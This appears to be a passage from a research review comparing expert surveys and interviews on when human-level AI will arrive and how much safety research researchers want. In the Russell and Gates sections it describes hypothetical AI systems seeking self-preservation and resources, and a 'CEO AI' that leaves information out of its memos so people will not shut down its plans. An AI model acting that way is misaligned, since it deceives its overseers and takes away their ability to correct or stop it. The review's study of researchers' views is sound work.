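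*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports a poll of attendees at a machine intelligence conference in January 2011, which received 35 replies, a response rate of about 41%. Respondents estimated when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. The median date for a 50% chance was 2050. According to AI Impacts' *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey*, a quarter of respondents put the date for a 10% chance at 2015 or earlier.

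Müller and Bostrom then ran the largest of these expert surveys in 2012 and 2013. They sent the same questions to about 550 people in four groups and received 170 replies. They also used the term HLMI, but for machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That is an easier target than the 2016 survey's, which covered every task.

| Poll | Who answered | What they dated | 10% | 50% | 90% |
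|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI@50, 2006 | 123 conference votes | Every aspect of human intelligence | Not asked | Median answer: over 50 years away | Not asked |
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 people at a conference on building AGI | Passing the Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Winter Intelligence, 2011 | 35 people at a conference on machine intelligence | Human-level machine intelligence | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
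| Philosophy and Theory of AI, 2012 | 43 conference participants, mostly not technical | Most human professions | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences, 2012 | 72 participants, mostly technical | Most human professions | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association, 2013 | 26 published AI researchers | Most human professions | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Most-cited AI authors, 2013 | 29 of the top 100 | Most human professions | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

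AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) lists a few other surveys. A 2005 survey of 26 contributors to technology reports, few of them in AI, gave a median date of 2085. A 2007 online poll of 888 people put the date between 2030 and 2050, and the researchers Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012 gave a median of 2035.

Robin Hanson got a very different result when he informally asked about ten AI experts how far their own subfield had come towards human-level ability in the past 20 years. About half the answers were between 5% and 10%, which at a steady pace means 200 to 400 years for the whole distance. Of six experts who commented on acceleration, only one had seen any. This helps to explain why Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away. His sample was tiny, and AI Impacts notes that similar questions in the 2016 survey did not, at least at first glance, produce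 such long timelines. But if his experts were typical, researchers could have thought progress was slow and still given a date around mid-century when asked for one.

### Who answered

People who thought AGI was close had more reason to attend an AGI conference, and people who thought the subject silly had little reason to answer a survey about it. Müller and Bostrom got replies from 65% of the AGI group and 49% of the philosophy group, whose conferences they had organised or hosted, but from only 29% of the most-cited authors and 10% of the Greek association. The AGI group therefore made up 42% of all respondents. The combined median was 2040, the same as the AGI group's, although the other three groups had medians of 2048 or 2050.

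The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, had spoken at the philosophy conference but refused to fill in the questionnaire, which he called biased and "a waste of time". To find out whether other non-respondents felt the same way, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random and pressed them by email to answer. Three did. Two were from the group of most-cited authors and expected HLMI earlier than the rest of that group, while the third, from the philosophy conference, gave a date 55 years after the median for participants there. Müller and Bostrom found no evidence that non-respondents expected later dates, but they acknowledged that the sample was too small for confidence. The 25 who still refused were the most likely to share Dreyfus's opinion.

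Few respondents ruled out HLMI. Only 4% answered "never" for the 50% date and 16.5% for the 90% date, compared with the 41% who chose "never" at AI@50. But the milestone was easier to reach, and doubters may not have replied, so these figures can't show that disbelief had become less common.

The surveys can't confirm Selman's story either. The most-cited authors gave a median of 2050 in 2013, while the pooled forecast in the 2016 survey was 2061. Because the 2016 survey asked about a more demanding milestone and reached a wider group, the later date doesn't rule out that individual researchers shortened their timelines as they became more concerned, and they may well have done so.

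Even a representative survey would have measured opinions that were probably not very reliable. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 predictions, dating back to 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each to a single date. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

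One popular explanation for the timing of AI predictions is that a date about twenty years away is close enough to make a person's work seem relevant but too far off for them to be embarrassed by it during their career. Another is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for the second, since only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

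They explain poor forecasts by pointing out that experts do well at tasks where they get quick feedback, and nobody had ever received feedback on the arrival of human-level AI. Most of the predicted dates still lay ahead, so the matching patterns don't prove that experts were less accurate than they thought. Published predictions also come from people who choose to make them, and the survey respondents in 2013 gave later dates. Still, the study is a good reason to spread a forecast over more years. For someone confident that AI would come late, that means a higher chance of early arrival, which strengthens the case for some safety work.

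### Mid-century dates and little safety work

By 2013, medians between 2040 and 2050 were common among the experts who answered. Müller and Bostrom also asked about the long-run effects of HLMI, assuming it would exist. On average, the most-cited authors gave a 13% chance that it would be bad on balance and another 8% that it would be extremely bad, which the questionnaire described as an existential catastrophe. In 2014, worldwide spending on the problem was still under $2 million.

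This gap remains despite the low response rate, even if all 71 of the most-cited authors who did not reply thought HLMI was impossible. About half of the 29 who replied thought there was at least a 10% chance of it by 2024, about 11 years away, which is around 14 of the 100 most-cited living authors in AI. Fourteen senior professors with students and grants could have built a safety field several times larger than the one that existed. The replies were anonymous, so a few of the 14 may already have been doing safety work, but too little was being done anywhere for many of them to have been involved.

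Researchers had earlier seen a real chance that intelligent machines would arrive but shown little interest in the danger. Of the respondents to Michie's 1972 poll who rated the risk that such machines would eventually take over human affairs, about half called it negligible and most of the others called it substantial.

Long timelines could still explain much of the neglect of safety research if researchers acted on their median estimate and ignored the chance that AI would arrive sooner. They may also have thought that nothing useful could be done yet. Müller and Bostrom concluded from their results that people should study the risks of superintelligence before it was too late, but they did not ask respondents whether they agreed. The AAAI panel discussed what research was worth doing but published no dates. Finding out whether the researchers who expected AI soonest also wanted more safety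 work would have required asking the same people both questions.

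## Surveys from 2016 to 2026

The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers covered both when they expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and how much safety research they wanted. AI Impacts, whose researchers had helped run it, repeated it in 2022 and 2023 with nearly the same wording. Most of the growth in support for safety research came while the expected date of HLMI barely changed. If long timelines had been holding back that support, it should have grown as the date came closer.

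### Samples and wording

All three surveys went to researchers who had recently published at leading venues. The 2016 survey covered the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (now called NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), and 21% of the researchers replied. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) went to about 4,271 people, roughly half of the researchers published at the same two conferences, and 738 (17%) replied. In October 2023, AI Impacts added four more venues, reached 18,459 working email addresses and offered each respondent $50. It received 2,778 replies (15%).

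The 2023 invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress, which gave people with strong opinions on AI risk little extra reason to reply. Fewer than 8% of that year's respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive. Grace and colleagues found that researchers with at least 1,000 citations replied at about 70% of the usual rate.

AI Impacts defined safety research as AI-related work that aims mainly to reduce the risks of AI systems rather than to improve their abilities. Its examples included making algorithms easier to interpret, formal verification, policy research and work on long-term existential risks. Respondents then rated how much society should prioritize such research, compared with its priority at the time, on a five-point scale from "much less" to "much more".

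The answers measure stated rather than revealed priorities, since a person can want society to do more safety research without planning to do any. Respondents also compared the amount they wanted with the current level, and the field was growing, so a respondent who chose "more" in 2022 wanted a larger field than one who chose it in 2016.

### Support and forecasts side by side

The table uses figures from Grace and colleagues. Full automation of labour is the point at which machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

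| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share wanting more priority for safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Number who answered that question | 167 | 263 | 1,329 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| 10% chance of full automation of labour | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |

From 2016 to 2022, the share of surveyed researchers who wanted more safety research rose by 19 percentage points, while the date by which they gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving moved by one year. Over the next year, that date moved 13 years closer and the share rose by two points.

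The forecast date for HLMI barely moved between 2016 and 2022, but the time left fell from 45 years to about 37. This gave researchers who cared about the time left some reason to become more concerned. In 2023 the time left fell to 24 years, a bigger drop than over the previous six years, but support barely changed.

The 10% date is a better guide to whether work should start now, but it fits the distance reading no better, because it moved four years later between 2016 and 2022 while support rose. The forecasts for full automation fit even less well. Their 50% date moved 26 years later over the same period, then 48 years earlier. Only 97 people answered that question in 2016, so the exact dates are uncertain, but they don't show timelines shortening while support grew.

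Some of the pattern could be due to chance. Allowing for sampling error alone, the rise in support from 2016 to 2022 was probably between 10 and 28 points, and the change from 2022 to 2023 was probably between a fall of four points and a rise of eight. So the first increase is real, and the second may be larger than measured, though probably smaller than the first.

The venues added in 2023 made little difference to the HLMI forecast, since people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave almost the same date as people who had published only at the other four. Turnover before 2022 is a more serious problem. The two original conferences had about five times as many authors in 2021 as in 2015, so most recipients of the 2022 survey were newcomers. Support may have risen because these newcomers had different opinions, without anyone changing their mind. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building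 insights*, which breaks down the 2022 answers, found that researchers with five years' experience or less were more sympathetic to alignment research than more experienced researchers.

Support rose by only two points after 2022, and a shortage of people left to persuade doesn't explain much of that slowdown. Between 2016 and 2022, the share of respondents who chose "much more" rose from 14% to 33%, the share who chose "about the same" fell from 38% to 20%, and the share who wanted less fell from 13% to 11%. Even if no one who wanted less would ever have changed their mind, support could still have risen by about 20 points after 2022. However, the support figure combines "more" and "much more", so it doesn't show how many people moved from the first to the second.

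The extra attention that AI safety received in 2023 makes the comparison between 2022 and 2023 harder to interpret, since a researcher who wanted more attention for safety in 2022 might have been satisfied a year later without caring any less. Support might also lag behind changes in timelines, and the 2023 survey came less than a year after ChatGPT's release. The rise in support before 2022 is better evidence against the view that support depends on how far off researchers think advanced AI is, because the pooled forecast barely shortened over that period.

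### How firmly researchers held these dates

AI Impacts used both versions of the question in every survey, so the difference between the answers they produce can't explain the trend. In 2023, even respondents who got the version that produces later dates estimated 34 years until high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), compared with 37 years in 2022 for both versions combined.

The effects of question wording raise doubts about whether the dates researchers gave were beliefs they acted on. *Some survey results!* (Grace, 2017) reports median estimates of the chance of HLMI within 20 years for two ways of asking. Respondents who considered HLMI directly gave a 10% chance. Those who first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then all jobs, gave 0.01%. The case for starting safety work early depends heavily on the chance of HLMI arriving in the next couple of decades,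 and the wording changed estimates of that chance a thousandfold.

A third of the 2016 respondents said they had given little or very little thought to when HLMI would arrive. A vague feeling that it was far off could still have steered them away from safety research, but it is less likely that many of them planned around a particular date.

Researchers are not especially good forecasters, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. Respondents to the 2016 survey gave a 50% chance that AI would beat professional game testers at all Atari games by late 2033. DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on Atari games in March 2020. A mistaken forecast can lead people to neglect a problem as easily as a correct one can, so such errors don't count against the distance reading.

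### The 2019 survey

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey that ran mainly in the autumn of 2019, between the first two AI Impacts surveys. The team contacted 3,030 researchers, including everyone who had answered in 2016, and 524 completed at least part of the survey. The new respondents gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060.

Of the 284 people who answered the question about safety research, 68% wanted it prioritized more. That question's broader definition can't explain the whole rise from 2016, because AI Impacts also got 68% when it returned to the original definition in 2022. If the 2019 figure is comparable, nearly all of the increase happened before OpenAI announced GPT-3.

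Timelines had not shortened by then. The 2019 survey produced a date of 2060 even for an easier target, machines that do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Zhang and colleagues also asked the original HLMI question again of people who had answered it in 2016. Among the 49 whose answers they could match, the combined date moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was too small for this change to be statistically significant, but it doesn't suggest that researchers were expecting HLMI sooner.

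Respondents in 2019 gave earlier dates than those in 2016 for 13 of 18 narrower milestones, and the date for a 50% chance of an AI-written bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034. Researchers may have grown more concerned because of progress they could see, even though their HLMI forecasts had not changed. But when Grace and colleagues compared 2016 with their later surveys, they found that forecasts for 15 of 18 milestones had moved later.

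The share of researchers who said that their area had advanced faster in the second half of their time in it fell from 67% in 2016 to 56% in 2022. Selman had attributed his colleagues' growing concern partly to accelerating progress. That may well be right about the years before 2016, but it doesn't explain why support kept rising afterwards.

### Russell's problem and the value of work today

AI Impacts also quoted Russell's argument and asked three questions about it. Russell argues that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls will often push the others to extreme values to do slightly better on its objective. For example, a system whose only aim is to cut a factory's costs might pollute a river as much as it could. Russell adds that a capable enough system will try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help it complete its task.

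Respondents rated how important this problem was and, compared with other problems in AI, how valuable it was to work on at the time and how hard it was.

| | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| At least moderately important | 70% | 82% |
| More than moderately important | 39% | 58% |
| Less or much less valuable to work on today | 63% | 40% |
| More or much more valuable to work on today | 8% | 27% |
| Harder or much harder than other problems | 33% | 57% |

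The 63% in 2016 combined 41% who called work on the problem less valuable and 22% who called it much less valuable. Since 70% of respondents accepted that the problem was at least moderately important, at least 33% must have held both opinions. But up to 30 of the 63 percentage points could have come from people who thought the problem unreal or unimportant, and so had no reason to value work on it at any date.

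Respondents who accepted the problem but gave work on it a low rating may have thought it was too early to start, and the word "today" in the question makes that interpretation plausible. But someone who expected HLMI in ten years could also have rated a year spent on the problem below a year spent on speech recognition, if they thought the problem vital but saw no workable way to attack it. AI Impacts did not ask whether the work would become more valuable later, or why respondents rated it as they did. The 97 interviews conducted in 2022 gave researchers more room to explain their views.

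The later answers make it less likely that researchers gave low ratings in 2016 mainly because they expected HLMI to be 45 years away. By 2022, the share who called work on the problem less valuable had fallen from 63% to 40%, although the expected date of HLMI had hardly moved and was still 37 years away.

One reason for the change is that more respondents thought the problem was important. They also thought it was harder to solve, but it may still have become easier to start working on. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which set out practical questions for machine learning researchers, appeared in the same month that the 2016 survey closed, and by 2022 people had been working on such questions for years. That would explain why the work looked more valuable, but there is no direct evidence that respondents were thinking this way.

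Grace read the 2016 answers more positively, pointing out that a third of respondents considered Russell's problem at least as valuable to work on as other problems in AI. This makes the small size of the safety field more puzzling. If respondents were typical of the 1,634 authors who received the survey, about 130 of them considered the problem more valuable than others. That is well over twice the number of full-time technical safety researchers in the world in 2015, so most of the 130 must have been working on something they considered less valuable. Long timelines can't explain this, because they had already taken timelines into account when they rated the value of working on the problem today. Funding, career incentives and a lack of the right skills are more plausible reasons.

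### Comparing individual researchers

Pooled figures can't show whether respondents with the shortest timelines also want the most safety research. Nobody appears to have published a person-by-person analysis of this for any of these surveys. Such an analysis would not be hard to do. AI Impacts has released anonymised answers, and although each respondent saw only a random selection of the questions, around 800 people probably answered both the HLMI question and the priority question in 2023.

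Zhang and colleagues write that researchers' timelines "could potentially shape their research priorities", but they do not present this as a finding. Their model of support for safety research, in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, includes gender, education, workplace and familiarity with the subject, but not timelines.

The available group comparisons don't support timelines as the explanation for sympathy towards alignment research. The field-building analysis found more sympathy among junior researchers, but in the 2016 and 2023 surveys seniority did not predict when people expected HLMI. The analysis also found more sympathy among people who had taken their first degree in North America, but in all three AI Impacts surveys, people who had studied in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than people who had studied in North America. In 2016 the gap was 44 years.

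The 2019 data show a similar mismatch. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave much earlier dates than those who had studied in North America, but they supported safety research about as much as those who had studied in the United States did.

These comparisons are weak because, within each region, the people with the shortest timelines could still be the strongest supporters of safety work. The North American group in 2022 also gave higher chances of HLMI turning out badly, which may have outweighed their later dates. The distance reading only predicts that timelines will matter among people who see the danger as equally serious, and testing that would require analysing individual answers.

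The field-building analysis found that people who had thought more about high-level machine intelligence, or about its effects on society, were more worried and more supportive of safety research. In the 2023 survey, respondents who had thought a lot about the subject also gave a higher median chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, at 9% compared with 5% among those who had thought little about it. Thinking about AI risk may make people worry, but people who are already worried have more reason to think about it.

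### Familiarity with safety ideas

Researchers may also have ignored safety because they knew little about it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of them academics. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the tendency of intelligent systems to seek things like self-preservation whatever their final goal, which is the second half of Russell's argument.

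Those who knew the idea better were less likely to think that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Beliefs about one aspect of control varied more. Of the people familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems as they grow more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

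About 9% of the sample were safety researchers, who know these terms from their work and chose that work for the same reasons that they are worried. They may account for part of the correlation. Field also had respondents read a short text, either an argument about technological risk, such as Russell's, or a news article for comparison. None of the texts changed their opinions much. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't suggest that an explanation alone would have led researchers to take up safety work.

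The larger 2019 survey supports the same conclusion. Respondents rated their familiarity with safety research from 0 to 4, and each additional point was associated with an increase of only about 0.1 in support for prioritizing that research more, measured on a five-point scale. The relationship was not statistically significant after the team corrected for multiple comparisons.

Field's survey also tested the "too early" argument more directly than any of the others, with the statement "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", where AGI meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. About 42% agreed, and on a scale from 1 to 5 the average was 3.18 among academics and 1.86 among safety researchers. Those who agreed accept that they don't worry about AGI because they think it is far away, or at least they don't mind agreeing with that view.

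However, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 19% must have agreed with both this and the "too far away" statement. They may have had nearer dangers in mind. Field also found that agreement with the "too far away" statement was associated with other beliefs about AI. The common-cause reading predicts this, since it treats a person's view of how far away AGI is as part of a general attitude to AI. Only 27% thought that existing machine learning methods could produce AGI, and people who doubt this have reason to think that safety work on today's systems won't carry over, however near AGI is.

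Survey answers are hard to interpret when a question asks about both risk and timing. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael and colleagues asked NLP researchers whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Grace and colleagues report that 36% of the 327 respondents agreed. The other 64% might have thought that AI this powerful would arrive after 2100, never arrive, or arrive this century but be safe.

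### Current forecasts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel separates "late" from "never" better than most of these surveys. It regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events). Its definition of AGI requires a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

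The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports panellists' answers to two questions about AGI, collected between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

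The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel will not recognise AGI this century. Multiplying the two answers gives about a 40% chance by 2050, and the overall chance would not reach 50% until the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the two medians may come from different people. The same calculation gives a 20% chance by 2039, soon enough to matter to anyone choosing a research career now.

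These dates aren't directly comparable with those from the AI Impacts surveys. The panel includes many people outside machine learning, and its definition of AGI leaves out physical work, which should make AGI easier to reach than HLMI. Requiring most panellists to agree could push the date later.

Some of the panel's shorter-term forecasts already look too slow. The median expert gave even odds that by 2030 an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. AI agents were finishing many day-long software tasks by December 2026, although they may not have succeeded 80% of the time.

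## Interviews with researchers

Surveys seldom let respondents explain their answers, but two sets of interviews asked AI researchers when they expected human-level AI, what they thought of its dangers, and why. Alexander Kruel, who posted on the community blog LessWrong as XiXiDu, began the first by email in 2011. Vael Gates, who works to bring researchers into AI safety, conducted the second in February and March 2022, less than a year before ChatGPT came out.

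### Kruel's written interviews

*XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) reproduces the standard email that Kruel sent to experts. In it, Kruel explained that he was not a journalist, had no formal academic ties and wanted to estimate "the academic awareness and perception of risks from AI".

AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* covers 37 interviewees, 20 of whom gave years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI. Their median answers were 2025, 2035 and 2070, so about half of the 20 saw at least a 10% chance within about 14 years. Yet most interviewees seem to have found it implausible that AI would wipe out humanity, although Shane Legg of DeepMind was a prominent exception.

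Kruel asked how likely extinction would be if someone built a self-modifying AI without proof that it was safe. Because the question was conditional on such an AI being built, long timelines can't easily explain the answers. A few people still mentioned time, including one who didn't expect machines to become as good as humans at hastening human extinction, at least "not in my lifetime".

Kruel also asked his early respondents whether people should work out how to make AI "provably friendly" before building AGI, and how much more money was needed to address the risk. Six researchers' answers show that their timelines were only loosely related to their priorities.

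| Respondent | 10%, 50% and 90% dates | Extinction from badly made AI | Safety work before AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nils Nilsson | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.01% this century | A little more money now, far more later |
| Brandon Rohrer | 2032, 2052, 2072 | Under 1% | No more money |
| Tim Finin | 20, 100 and 200 years away | 0.1% | Not important |
| Michael Littman | 2050, 2062, 2112 | Practically zero | Proof of friendliness is impossible |
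| David Plaisted | No idea | People will take safeguards | Build in some kind of ethical system |
| Pat Hayes | Rejected the question | Zero | Not important |

Nilsson, one of the founders of AI as a discipline, estimated when machines would be able to do about 80% of people's jobs at least as well as people. He gave a 90% chance that they would then become vastly superhuman within five years. He put the risk of extinction this century at 0.01%. Long timelines explain little of why this estimate is so low, because he thought such machines would probably arrive by 2100. If they do, his figures imply a risk of about 0.011%.

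Nilsson still wanted safety work to start, with spending that grew as AGI came closer. That is a reasonable way for a timeline to affect priorities, and it led him to ask for more than people were spending in 2011. Rohrer, a roboticist at Sandia National Laboratories, gave almost the same dates as Nilsson for a 10% and a 50% chance of AGI but wanted no extra money. He called his answers "wild-ass guesses", so the numbers are weak evidence, but different timelines can't be why the two men disagreed about funding.

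Finin, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, also gave a 10% chance within 20 years, though his median was a century away. He thought awareness of the risk was "about right". His distant median may explain that view, but he put the risk of extinction so low that he might have said the same with a median of 2040.

Plaisted, of the University of North Carolina, comes closest to saying that he himself is not worried because advanced AI is far off. He had long wondered about such questions and was surprised that people weren't more concerned, but he said that "the problems with AI seem so difficult that I'm not worried".

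Hayes, who had spent his career studying how machines represent knowledge, thought that "human-level intelligence" had no clear meaning and called the idea of extinction by AI "ludicrous". He imagined a superintelligent machine as an unworldly thinker that answers questions and wants nothing, unless somebody deliberately builds it to want power. Someone with this view has no reason to do safety work, no matter when they expect such a machine to arrive, as the common-cause reading predicts.

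Jürgen Schmidhuber, a Swiss-based researcher, was trying to build self-improving AI. His timeline was short enough to make safety work urgent, but he declined to pursue it because he thought it would fail. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, published in June 2011, he gave a high chance that within a few decades an AI would improve itself to far beyond human level in hours or days. But he said attempts to ensure that all AIs were provably friendly "seem doomed", because once the recipe was public, people would build AIs with all sorts of goals.

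Some respondents said their colleagues were unconcerned about AI risk because it seemed far off. Schmidhuber said most people in the field "don't think it's relevant right now". Hector Levesque, a Canadian researcher who declined to give dates, said concern was low because the technology was well behind past predictions. An anonymous expert, whose answer Kruel paraphrased, accepted that an AI could in principle take over the world but thought the issue would become pressing only later. These remarks support that explanation of the general mood, though Schmidhuber and Levesque were describing other people's views.

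### Littman from 2011 to 2025

Littman, who studied how machines learn from rewards, is the respondent whose opinions are easiest to follow over time. He told Kruel there was only a 10% chance of human-level AI before 2050, which seems like a good case for waiting. But in the comments on *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*, he explained that he had mostly been "cheeky" about that year. He had once plotted how quickly algorithms for a hard logic problem were improving, and the line crossed a critical value in 2050, but he didn't have much confidence in the result.

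His other answers didn't depend on the date. He thought an AI could not become superintelligent by introspection, because intelligence involves trying things in the world to see what works. He also doubted that anyone could prove an AI friendly, since humans aren't provably friendly to each other even after thousands of years of practice.

Littman was also tired of the subject. He said that after every robot demonstration, someone asked whether it was the first step towards Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. He compared the question to "have you stopped beating your wife" and said that it ended all useful discussion of the research. Researchers who mainly hear about AI risk this way have a reason to avoid the subject that is unrelated to their beliefs about timelines.

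By 2015 Littman was at Brown University. Polhemus (2015), in *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI*, quotes him as calling predictions of computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us" unrealistic. He gave a fuller argument in *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017). He said that AGI was far off, both in years and in the conceptual work remaining, and that so many breakthroughs were still needed that nobody could do productive work on the risk yet.

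This is the "too early" argument, and Littman's version depends mostly on its second premise, that nobody knows what form AGI will take. He had skimmed "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and thought that getting better at specifying what people want from a machine was a great research problem. He was working on it himself because it would be useful right away, but he didn't think it would help with AGI. So a count of people working on long-term safety would leave him out, even though his research overlapped with theirs.

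The interviewer then asked what Littman would work on if AGI needed only more engineering of existing methods, which would remove the second premise and make AGI much nearer. Littman found this hard to imagine. He thought loss of control probably still wouldn't be among the most urgent problems, but he was very unsure. In 2025, when AI was far more capable, he told a podcast from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) that people were in charge and "Programs are not in charge, they're programs" (*Why AI isn't as scary as you think with Michael Littman*, 2025). The pooled expert forecast had moved much closer by then. Littman may not have shortened his own forecast, but his 2017 answer suggests that doing so would not have been enough to change his mind about loss of control.

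### Who replied to Kruel

AI Impacts classified 27 of Kruel's interviewees. Ten were trying to build AGI, 13 were other AI researchers and four were neither. People building AGI tend to give early dates, so the median of 2035 probably doesn't represent the field.

By June 2011 most of the experts Kruel had contacted had not replied, and a few had replied on condition that he didn't publish their answers. Later refusals show some of the reasons. One expert did not "feel comfortable answering your questions for a public audience". Another would not give a firm opinion publicly but might be "more forthcoming" in a bar. A third described himself as a roboticist rather than a futurist, and a fourth said company policy barred him from taking part. Some of these people thought they didn't know enough. Still, researchers who won't discuss a subject under their own names are unlikely to take it up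 as a career, and the refusals are small but direct evidence that reputation mattered.

LessWrong readers also criticized the project. One warned that the questions seemed loaded and might make researchers less receptive to serious arguments about AI risk. Kruel had, for instance, called an AI "badly done" if it could modify itself and was "not provably non-dangerous", which treated proof of safety as the normal standard. His question about friendliness covered both the order of research and money, and respondents often answered only one part. The phrase "human-level" caused so much trouble that he later replaced it with a list of skills such as mathematics and programming, and he also dropped the question about money. At one point, an edit to XiXiDu's *Interview Series On Risks From AI* described the whole series as "unreflective, poorly thought-out".

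Readers' comments on the answers could be harsh too. Kruel passed on one respondent's remark: "You asked, I answered, they think I'm an idiot." This exchange may have been some academics' first contact with people who worried about AI risk.

### Gates's 97 interviews

Gates had a better sample, with 92 of the 97 interviewees selected at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, according to the project page, *Interviews*. The other five came through recommendations. Many interviewees were early in their careers. Doctoral students were the largest group, at 38, and the median age was about 30. Gates did not report on the page how many people declined, and those who agreed may have been more interested in the subject than their colleagues.

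Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes and followed a script. After asking some general questions about the benefits and risks of AI, Gates described the progress from AlexNet to GPT-3 and suggested that continued investment might lead to systems able to replace all current human jobs, such as a "CEO AI". Gates then asked whether this would ever happen, and if so when.

Gates then asked for opinions on two arguments about risk, which closely resemble the two halves of Russell's argument. In the first, the alignment argument, someone asks the CEO AI to maximise profit without side effects but can't specify this precisely enough. In the second, the AI leaves information out of its memos so that people won't shut down its plans. Gates also asked some interviewees whether they would work on alignment.

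Zi Cheng Huang, with help from Gates, then read the transcripts and tagged the common answers. Maheen Shermohammed and Gates analysed the tags. The taggers could see each person's other answers, and nobody checked all the tags a second time. One person could also receive contradictory tags. Of the 95 people who responded to the alignment argument, 55 called it valid at some point and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 said both. The analysis usually counted people who said both as accepting the argument.

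### What the interviewees expected

Three quarters of the interviewees, 73 people, said at some point that AGI would come. Of these, 32% expected it within 50 years, 40% in 50 to 200 years and 18% after more than 200 years, while 28% gave a very wide range. The shares add up to more than 100% because some people gave several answers.

The interviewees gave later dates than the surveys would suggest. AI Impacts surveyed authors from the same two conferences a few months afterwards and got a pooled median of 2060, but only 23 of the 97 interviewees said "within 50 years". Adding everyone else who gave a wide range brings the total to 39. Gates had talked about replacing jobs, and the survey question about occupations also produced much later dates than the question about tasks.

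None of the researchers in natural language processing, the field that produced ChatGPT later that year, gave a date within 50 years.

People who expected AGI within 50 years or after more than 200 were more likely to call the alignment argument valid than people who expected it in between. These differences are very noisy, since at most 13 people expected AGI after more than 200 years. The pattern roughly reversed for the second argument, about AIs resisting shutdown, with the 50-to-200-year group tending to agree most. A more consistent difference was that people who thought AGI would never come were less likely to accept either argument than people who thought it would.

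People's objections also had little to do with dates. Some thought that developers would solve alignment in the normal course of their work, or that testing would catch problems before a system's release. Others said that humans have alignment problems too, or that alignment needn't be perfect. Seven people did say that safety researchers would need to know what type of AGI was coming, which was Littman's point.

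### Who would work on alignment

Willingness to do alignment research followed timelines more closely. Of the 73 people who thought AGI would come, 22% were interested in such research or already doing it, compared with none of those who said only that it would never come. Interest was lower among people who expected AGI later, and those who expected it to take more than 200 years were about as uninterested as those who said never. The three people already doing alignment research all expected AGI within 50 years.

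This is what the distance reading predicts. The interviews also allow a comparison between individuals, which the published survey results don't. But Gates tended not to ask the question of people who thought AGI would never happen or who rejected the arguments, to avoid frustrating them. Only about half of the interviewees gave an answer that the analysts could classify. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

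| Interviewees | Number | Gave a clear answer about alignment work | Interested or already doing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said at some point that AGI would come | 73 | 45 | 16 |
| Said only that it would not | 21 | 5 | 0 |
| Called the alignment argument valid | 55 | 37 | 12 |
| Did not call it valid | 40 | 13 | 4 |

The "nobody" among the disbelievers therefore refers to only five people. If the 16 interested people had been distributed at random among the 50 who answered, there would still be about a 13% chance that none of the five disbelievers was interested. Among people who expected AGI and gave a clear answer, 36% were interested, rather than 22%.

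The table also shows that about a third of those who accepted the alignment argument were interested or already involved, about the same share as among those who didn't. Selection may be hiding a real difference, because Gates was more likely to ask sceptics about their interest if they seemed open to it. But the same selection weakens the result for timelines, so it would be inconsistent to trust one result and dismiss the other.

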